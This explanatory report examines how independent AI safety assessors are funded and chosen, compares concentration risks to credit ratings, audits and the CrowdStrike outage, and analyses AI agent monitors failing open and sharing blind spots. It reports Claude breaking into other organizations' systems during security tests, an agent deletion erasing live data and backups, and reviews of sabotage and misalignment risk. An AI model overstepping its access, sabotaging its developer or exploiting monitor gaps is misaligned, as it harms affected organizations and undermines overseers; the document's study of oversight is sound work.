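Adding assessors can raise the share of clients that leave after being criticized, but losing a client does less damage to an assessor only if it has more clients. Few companies develop the most capable AI models, so an assessor that specializes in those models will always depend heavily on each client.

A single assessor could be more independent than several competing ones. If six developers all had to use the same firm, each would provide only a sixth of the firm's income, and none could take its business elsewhere. This works only if the law requires the assessments, because otherwise a developer that dislikes its report could stop buying them. Even then, a monopoly would have little reason to keep its prices down or its methods up to date.

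Competition can also weaken an assessor's incentive to protect its reputation for honesty. People usually expect this incentive to keep assessors independent, because nobody trusts a report from a firm that flatters its clients. Suppose a firm can keep $2 million in fees by softening a report, with a 20% chance that someone finds out and the firm loses all its future profits. If those profits are worth $15 million, softening the report has an expected cost of $3 million, so the firm does better by staying honest. If competition has cut them to $5 million, the expected cost is only $1 million, and the firm does better by softening the report.

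### Credit ratings, pollution audits and the Big Four

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business in the United States. Then Fitch, a smaller rival, increased its share of corporate ratings from about a tenth to about a third. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) uses data from 1995 to 2006 to compare industries and years in which Fitch had a larger share with those in which it had a smaller one.

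Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. A typical increase in Fitch's share went with a rise of roughly a tenth to a half of a notch, the smallest step on the rating scale. The ratings also matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less accurately.

Other economists dispute that competition caused the decline. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) found no link between Fitch's share and rating levels after allowing for lasting differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that would have had high ratings anyway. Even if so, a third competitor didn't make the ratings stricter.

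The evidence on payment is stronger because it comes from a randomized trial. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited each year, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy.

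Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The researchers introduced most of the rules together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

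Auditing is an example of an oversight market with very few sellers. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit most large companies. The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) that these four firms audited 98% of American public companies with revenue above $1 billion. In its survey, 82% of large companies said they had a choice of three firms or fewer. One reason is that an auditor can't sell certain other services to the companies it audits, so a firm that already advises a company may be unable to audit it.

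Studies disagree on whether this concentration harms audits. Jeff Boone, Inder Khurana and K. K. Raman (2012) compared American cities and found that auditors in more concentrated markets gave clients more leeway in how they reported earnings. Nathan Newton, Dechun Wang and Michael Wilkins (2013) also compared cities, and found that companies later had to correct their accounts more often where auditors faced more competition. The number of audit firms seems to be a poor guide to the honesty of audits, at least within the range these studies covered.

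AI assessment has almost the same incentive problem. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that AI audits could repeat the failures of other fields, where companies select, pay or employ their own auditors. They cite the hiring-software company HireVue, which hired a consulting firm to do an audit and then controlled how the public learned about it.

An AI assessor's work is harder to check than a pollution auditor's or a rating agency's. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings, and a bond's rating can eventually be compared with whether the bond defaulted. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model will misbehave in some future situation, so two honest assessors could look at the same evidence and disagree. Checking an assessor's work would also require the developer to give a second team the same access.

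Independence also doesn't make an overseer competent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, has no commercial stake in the facial recognition software it tests. But Raji and colleagues point out that for years it didn't measure whether the software made more errors on some groups than on others. Outside activists and academics drew attention to the problem, and some systems turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

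### When a developer owns the testing tool

OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which also tests competitors' models, and can now decide which attacks Promptfoo adds and which faults its engineers fix first. The purchase didn't change who can use the free version.

An owner could bias a comparison without falsifying any result. Suppose a testing tool runs 100 attacks that hide instructions in documents and 100 that apply repeated pressure over a long conversation. The owner's model fails 4 of the first kind and 16 of the second. A rival's model fails 12 and 8, so each model fails 20 times. If the next version of the tool keeps all the document attacks but only a quarter of the conversation attacks, we would expect the owner's model to fail 8 times and the rival's 14, which would make the owner's model look much safer.

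There is no sign that OpenAI has done this, and Promptfoo's open-source code makes it harder to do unnoticed. Outsiders can inspect the tests and maintain their own version if they don't like OpenAI's changes. They are less likely to notice attacks that OpenAI never adds to the tests.

Anthropic, by contrast, moved its testing tool Petri to a nonprofit. Most users can't easily judge whether the tests are fair, so it helps if the people who choose them don't work for a company whose models the tool compares.

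Concentration adds more to the risk from developers owning overseers than to the risk from developers paying them. If a developer buys one of ten good testing tools, customers can still choose among nine independent ones, but if only three firms can assess the most capable models, buying one leaves just two that are independent.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR is a useful test of how much access matters, because it has few of the other conflicts. METR says it is funded mainly by donations, refuses money from AI companies and won't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept a lot of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for use of their models. In August 2026 it reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it isn't short of other support.

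In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20, 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

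They had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore agree that the risk was low but put too much trust in the monitoring. That mistake would matter more with each new model, because limited capability stops being a protection as models improve.

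Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback led only to minor changes and didn't alter their conclusions. But they worked from the report alone, so they couldn't look for problems that Anthropic had missed or left out.

The terms have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published that October, Anthropic (2026) said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Six METR staff members have company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Sizov, 2026), but it can require them to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can then say publicly whether it considers the removal justified.

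Deeper access produced a report that readers can check only in part. In *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, Bot Mutiny (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

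One difference between the public and private evidence did come out. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might well be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "About two" would have told readers more, although the public statement wasn't false and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

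METR has criticized Anthropic despite depending on it for access. In May 2026, reviewing an earlier report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. But outsiders can see only the criticisms that METR published, so they can't tell whether it softened others to protect the relationship.

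Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the government examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and too many personal ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

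Gyges is right that METR has no power over Anthropic, but an assessor can be useful without power. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. Preparing for METR's outside review the following month exposed a gap in that search. While gathering transcripts to share, Anthropic found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

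### Who should pay and choose the assessors

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it says a shared pool or a government should pay for such evaluations once a suitable arrangement exists. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code.

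Accenture looks very independent when measured by the share of its revenue that would come from Anthropic. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture over five years, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the firm's revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the people doing the evaluation may have only one client, and their colleagues elsewhere in the firm depend on Claude.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar problem with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. But Enron was one of the most important clients of the Houston office that ran the audit. More than half of the $52 million was for consulting and other services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen much more than the audit fee.

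Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would probably stop Accenture from evaluating a developer whose products it also helps customers use, and stop large security vendors from assessing a developer while selling it other products. But the rule would leave developers with fewer qualified assessors to choose from, as the Big Four's clients have found with auditors, and an assessor could still worry about losing the assessment fee.

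Central funding addresses that worry. Suppose six developers each had to pay $10 million a year into a pool that bought 12 assessments at $5 million each. A developer that disliked its report would still owe the $10 million, and the assessor would still get its fee. The assessors would then depend on whoever ran the pool, so it would matter a great deal whether a public body or an association of AI developers ran it. Donations have the same weakness, since METR can pay its staff without pleasing Anthropic but still depends on its donors.

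A pool works best if developers can't pick their assessors from it, and the number of assessors then starts to matter. If there are three and one has a conflict of interest, one of the remaining two must do the assessment and the other must check it. Each knows in advance who will review its work, so they may go easy on each other. With ten assessors, a random draw would make the reviewer hard to predict. More competition among assessors can therefore improve independence, but only once someone other than the developer chooses them.

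An oversight board could run both the pool and the draw. Raji and colleagues compare audit systems by how they choose targets, protect auditors' independence, provide access, set professional standards and act on the results, and a board could do most of this for AI. In accounting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and is funded by mandatory fees on public companies and brokers. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the board reduces the conflict of interest without removing it.

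### Legal rights of access

None of these changes would help an assessor that can't see the evidence. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed had some way for auditors to get confidential information, such as a right to enter a factory or read a company's accounts. AI assessors mostly rely on the developer's consent to get such information.

Burnat and Davidson suggest, based on an economic model, that a right of access would be most valuable when customers can't easily change AI developers. In their invented example, independent audits that roughly doubled the developer's exposure to penalties would cut the chance of harm from 37% to about 19%, even if customers remained locked in. The reasoning is sound as long as the developer can't block the audits and penalties can result from the evidence they produce.

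The European Union comes closest to having such a right. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and demand access to the models. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, but an assessor such as METR can't use them unless the Commission appoints it.

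Developers can show they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that describes how they identify and limit serious risks. It also calls for independent outside evaluations, but makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Developers still choose the evaluators and generally pay them.

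American rules are weaker. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Developers have to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to hire any or give evaluators any right of access.

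A law that holds companies to their own frameworks also depends on what the companies promise in them. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven of the developers got no credit for involving internal auditors. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider", which make a commitment hard to violate. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could be doing better or worse in practice.

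At the federal level, developers have mostly made promises. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the bill stronger in some ways than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others, but doubts that it would be better than no bill, because it would override so much state law.

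### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Cost is the weakest objection to mandatory assessments, because developers that spend billions on AI could easily afford the salaries. Finding enough qualified people would be harder. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Repeating it twice a year at six developers would take six or seven full-time people. If each assessment covered ten questions of that size, the work would take more than 60 people, and METR's website lists about 25 technical staff.

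Secrecy is a more serious concern, because an assessor with access to several developers would be an attractive target for spies, and a leak could help competitors or criminals. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A single central assessor would hold every developer's secrets, which is an argument for having several assessors.

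Developers can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing information, so it helps if someone else judges what they withhold. METR did this in March 2026 for a report on whether Claude might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that publishing them would have hurt the company while telling the public little. That judgment is more credible than Anthropic's own would have been, but Anthropic had invited METR, and an assessor with a legal right of access would have less reason to avoid offending the company.

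The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Many people with that expertise have worked at AI developers or have friends there. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Applying the same standard to AI evaluators would remove some of the obvious conflicts, but it could disqualify many of the people best able to do the work.

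A regulator could relax the rules on social ties at first and tighten them as more people gain experience. In the meantime, splitting the few experts among many competing firms would leave each firm too small to examine a large developer properly. One or two well-staffed assessors with guaranteed funding and a legal right of access would probably be more independent than a dozen that have to compete for the developers' approval.

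## What concentration does to resilience

One or two well-funded assessors may be more independent than a dozen weak ones, but their mistakes would affect more developers. Software vendors pose this risk on a larger scale, because they can change their product on millions of machines at once. Engineers call it a correlated failure when several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a blind spot. The best-known case in endpoint security is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024.

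### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike updates its Falcon sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor, which contain code and go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, it sends out small files that list the patterns of behavior the sensor should look for. Because these files are data rather than code, CrowdStrike can release them quickly when attackers change their methods. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to one of these files, Channel File 291.

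The file helps the sensor detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. CrowdStrike added this kind of detection in February 2024, with a mistake that took five months to cause trouble:

1. A definitions file stated that each detection rule would check 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. In CrowdStrike's tests and in the first rules it released, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything. The sensor never tried to read the missing value, so nothing went wrong.
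3. On July 19, CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field.
4. The program that checks these files before release approved the new one, because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
5. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for the 21st value, read past the end of its list and tried to use invalid memory.

Falcon's sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel, so the error crashed Windows itself. The sensor also starts early, so many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't help machines that had already crashed. Computers running Linux or macOS don't use Channel File 291, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, and they kept working.

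The fault reached so many customers at once because CrowdStrike didn't release these files in stages. Customers could delay new versions of the sensor, but not new detection files. Any Windows machine that had a recent sensor and was online during those 78 minutes could receive the faulty file.

### Testing and staged release

CrowdStrike corrected each error in the chain. Its build tools now check that the number of inputs matches, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. Automated tests try a specific value in every field instead of wildcards. CrowdStrike also tests every new rule, whereas it used to stress-test only one example of each type. It hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

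The most important change for resilience was staged release. CrowdStrike now sends a new rule to a small test group first, then to successively larger groups of customers, and waits after each step to check for crashes and false alarms. Customers can also choose where and when they receive new rules.

If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to a random 1% of machines and waited an hour before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But if updates went to 1%, then 10%, then 100% of machines, an hour apart, most customers would get protection against a new attack two hours late. That delay matters most when the attack spreads itself in minutes.

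Someone also has to install each update first. An airport has good reason to wait until others have tried it, but if every customer waits, nobody discovers its faults. The vendor and a group of volunteers can go first, provided their machines resemble those of the customers who wait.

Staged release works best for failures that are easy to see. A crash shows up within minutes, but an update that makes a product miss more attacks produces fewer alerts, which may look like an improvement. To find that kind of fault, the vendor has to replay known attacks against each new version before sending it to the next group.

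### Why the damage was so large

Microsoft estimated that the outage hit 8.5 million devices, as Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. Even if those companies had owned all 8.5 million devices, they would have lost about $635 per device. The estimate leaves out smaller companies, most public bodies, and passengers and patients whose flights and operations were cancelled.

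In Gately's *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (2024), Microsoft vice president David Weston explained the damage by pointing to CrowdStrike's customers, "enterprises that run many critical services". The world's billion or so Windows machines include many home computers, which rarely run Falcon and would each have inconvenienced only one household by crashing. Delta Air Lines canceled around 7,000 flights, partly because its crew-assignment software couldn't catch up with the disruption, and put its losses at about $500 million.

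CrowdStrike's share of endpoint sales, about 18% in IDC's 2022 figures, is also a poor guide to the damage because it doesn't show which customers share the supplier. Consider five cities with five hospitals each, and five vendors that each protect five hospitals. In both arrangements below, every vendor has 20% of the market and the HHI is 2,000.

| Who uses which vendor | What happens when one vendor fails |
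|---|---|
| Each city's hospitals use five different vendors | Every city loses one hospital, and the other four can take its patients |
| All the hospitals in a city use the same vendor | One city loses all five hospitals |

Patients are safer when hospitals use different vendors, because the hospitals can stand in for one another. But using different vendors can make a service less reliable when it needs every company in a chain. Suppose a delivery depends on a factory, a port, a railway, a warehouse and a trucking company. If each uses a different one of the five vendors, a failure at any vendor stops the delivery. If they all use the same vendor, only a failure at that vendor does.

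A regulator that wanted to limit this risk would need to know which vendor each hospital or airline uses. Market shares, even for a single industry, would not be enough.

### The monoculture argument

Security experts had warned about the risk of many computers running the same software long before the outage. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared the world's reliance on Windows to a monoculture, a farm that grows only one crop. A single flaw in Windows could let an attack spread between computers around the world, just as one disease can destroy the whole harvest.

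The argument depends on a distinction between redundancy and diversity. A backup generator lets a hospital survive a random fault in the main one, but a spare computer with the same flaw as the first doesn't help if an attack can reach both. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that governments require different systems, with no operating system running on more than half the machines in a government or critical industry. The trade association that published the report had pressed for action against Microsoft in antitrust cases, though it said the experts had reached their conclusions independently.

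The 2024 outage partly fits the argument. Spare Windows machines with Falcon didn't help, because they crashed too. But no attacker caused the fault, and it reached each computer directly from CrowdStrike's update service instead of spreading between computers. A 50% limit would have made a difference only in industries where Falcon ran on more than half the machines, and losing just under half of a country's hospitals would still be a disaster.

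In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, described three flaws in its reasoning. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and other software. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. Second, diversity takes money and expertise, so a company may be safer with one system that experts have secured than with two that they have not. Third, a company can choose among only a few operating systems, whereas farmers in South America grow hundreds of kinds of potato. Running two systems is little better than running one, because an attacker who gets through either may reach the rest of the network.

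The first objection doesn't apply well to the July outage. Differences in firewalls and settings can stop a worm, but they didn't stop a file that every customer's sensor accepted from CrowdStrike. The second does apply. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft, replying to Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), noted that an airline standardizes its aircraft to save money on purchasing and maintenance, even though one design fault could then ground its whole fleet. An airline that ran two endpoint products would also have to train its staff on both.

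But the cheapest choice for one company may be dangerous for everyone. An airline that standardizes on Falcon pays for its own canceled flights, but not for the added disruption when its competitors' flights stop the same day and its passengers can't rebook. If many airlines make the same sensible choice, their combined risk is larger than any one of them has reason to consider.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommended, as a compromise, running the same software everywhere but automatically varying some of its internal details. They had worked out the idea at a workshop for the US Air Force, which was moving its desktop computers to one standard set of software. The workshop report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates attacks into those that exploit bad settings, those that exploit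 errors in the software, and those that exploit the trust one machine places in another.

A standard setup protects against bad settings, because experts can choose the settings once for everyone. But it gives attackers more reason to look for errors in the software. Each computer can arrange its memory differently, so that an attack built for one arrangement fails on most others. The experts at the workshop believed that bad settings were the most common weakness, but they had no data to confirm it.

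Automatic variation often turns a break-in into a crash. This is a good tradeoff for an office computer with secret files, but a bad one for an air traffic control system, which has to keep running. Automatic variation would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because that was a crash to begin with.

### The case for consolidation

A single vendor can also make customers safer. Attackers exploit gaps between different companies' products, as CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, has argued, and a company with six security products has more connections to set up and maintain. A large vendor can fix a fault for everyone at once. CrowdStrike developed the first correction to its build tools on the day of the outage, and ten days later about 99% of Windows sensors were back online. If twenty small vendors had copied the same faulty component, some would probably have taken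 much longer.

The choice between one large vendor and several small ones depends on how quickly damage grows with the number of customers affected. Suppose every vendor has an independent 5% chance of a serious outage each year.

| | One vendor | Ten equal vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one outage in a year | 5% | 40% |
| Average share of customers that lose service in a year | 5% | 5% |
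| Chance that more than half of customers lose service in the same year | 5% | About 3 in a million |

With ten equal vendors instead of one, outages are more frequent but much smaller, and the average customer is no better off. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a major outage each year. If an outage that hits 10% of customers costs $1 billion and one that hits all of them costs $10 billion, the average yearly cost is about $0.5 billion in both markets. But damage often grows faster than the number of customers affected, because nobody is left to take over the work. If an outage that hits everyone costs $30 billion, the average yearly cost is $1.5 billion with one vendor and still about $0.5 billion with ten.

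If better testing cut the single vendor's chance of an outage from 5% to 1%, its average yearly cost would fall to $0.3 billion, less than the average for ten vendors. Everyone would still lose service together about once a century, so a government that worries mainly about disasters might still prefer ten vendors.

Consolidation is easiest to defend when the vendor tests thoroughly and releases updates in stages. CrowdStrike did neither well enough in July 2024, although it was one of the two largest endpoint security vendors. Most of its customers stayed, so the risk of losing customers may not give vendors a strong reason to spend more on testing.

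### When an AI monitor stops working

A monitor for AI agents can fail by shutting down, which everybody soon notices, or by missing a dangerous action while it is still running.

When a monitor stops working, its customers must either halt their AI agents (failing closed) or let them run unsupervised (failing open). Microsoft's Copilot Studio fails open by default, letting a command run if the monitor hasn't responded within a second.

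When its monitor goes down, a customer can compare the cost of halting its AI agents with the cost of letting them run unmonitored. In an invented example, a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour, one in 100,000 of those actions would cause $1 million of damage, and the monitor normally catches 89% of the dangerous ones. Running for an hour without the monitor then adds $89,000 of damage on average. If halting the agents costs $20,000 an hour, the company should halt them. If only one action in a million is dangerous, the added damage averages $8,900 an hour, and the company should let them run.

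Few companies can estimate these numbers well, and the right answer usually depends on the action. While the monitor is down, an AI agent that reads documents can often continue safely, but one that deletes databases or sends payments should wait. A company can set the monitor to fail open for actions that are easy to undo and closed for the rest. That rule would have mattered at PocketOS, where one deletion erased both the live data and the backups.

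In a concentrated market, many companies are exposed to the same product's failures. If half of all companies use the same monitor and it fails closed, their AI agents all stop at once, much as Falcon's customers lost their computers. If it fails open, the agents all keep running unsupervised. A vendor's default setting may matter more than any single customer's decision, because many customers never change it.

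A backup monitor from a second vendor reduces the problem, but much less if both monitors depend on the same supplier. Suppose each monitor is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. But if both rent an AI model from the same developer, and a third of their downtime comes from that developer's outages, they will be down together for nearly three hours a year.

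The backup doesn't have to be as good as the main monitor. A short list of fixed rules on the customer's own computers could block deletions and payments until the main monitor returns. The rules would also block some harmless work, but they wouldn't need an outside model or an internet connection.

An outage can occasionally be safer when an AI agent and its monitor share a supplier. Anthropic provides both in Claude Code, so an outage that stopped the monitor would often stop the agent too. A monitor from another company could fail while the agent kept working unmonitored. The drawback of using one developer for both is that the monitor may share the agent's blind spots even when it is working.

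### When two monitors miss the same action

A company might use two monitors to catch more dangerous actions. If each misses 10% of them and their errors are independent, both miss the same action only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if the same cases tend to be hard for both monitors, they will miss many of the same actions.

The correlation between their errors, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if one monitor's misses tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same actions. If each monitor misses a share p of dangerous actions, the chance that both miss is

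p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two monitors each have a probability p of missing a problem, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the chance of a joint miss if the monitors are independent, and the second is the amount the correlation adds. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between errors | Both monitors miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
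|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a second monitor catches less than half of what the first one misses. The company would do slightly better with a single monitor that missed 5% than with these two, and it would have fewer false alarms.

Adding a weaker monitor can provide more protection than adding a stronger one if the weaker one makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the second monitor misses 30% of dangerous actions, three times as many as the first, but the correlation between their errors is only 0.1. Using a version of the formula for unequal monitors, both would miss about 4.4% of dangerous actions, compared with 5.5% for the two better monitors. Companies that buy the two most accurate products may therefore get less protection than they expect.

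### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Many monitors use an AI model to decide whether an action is dangerous, so it matters how often different models make the same errors. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and from judges, which are AI models that grade other models' answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses among the three wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when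 they came from different companies and had different designs. These percentages aren't values of ρ, because they count only the questions that both models got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with oversight in mind. They devised a measure of how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models.

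The researchers also had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models to thousands of difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging is likely to mark the wrong answer correct. This is a particular concern for developers that use one of their own models to monitor another.

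Both studies used models that are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs from a general test, the judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, which is close to what the joint-miss formula predicts at that correlation for two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time.

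On 300 pairs from a dataset about safe answers, the correlation was 0.60 and the average accuracy was 71%. A majority vote lowered accuracy to 68%. This is the more worrying result because safety judgments are closer to a monitor's job than general questions are, though the sample is small.

### Why adding more judges helps so little

Statisticians can express the effect of shared errors as an effective number of independent judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide as much independent evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding judges can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 it never passes two. The effective number doesn't directly predict how often the judges' majority vote will be right.

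*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, which gave a reliable standard for comparison. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 percentage points.

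The models were also wrong 9% of the time when all nine gave the same answer. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested a larger panel of 32 models on three similar tasks and still found only about two effective votes. They also found that the choice of judges can matter more than the number. In panels of five or seven, they replaced one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different errors. The panels' diversity improved by 25% to 56% on a separate measure, and their accuracy rose slightly.

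Hossain and colleagues got a similar result by mixing leading models with small, freely available ones. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 across all the pairs in the study, compared with only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Weak judges are useful mainly where the strong ones often fail. On the safety dataset, the mixed group's majority was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the six leading models alone, but on the general test, the group of GPT, Claude and Grok beat the mixed group, 93% to 92%.

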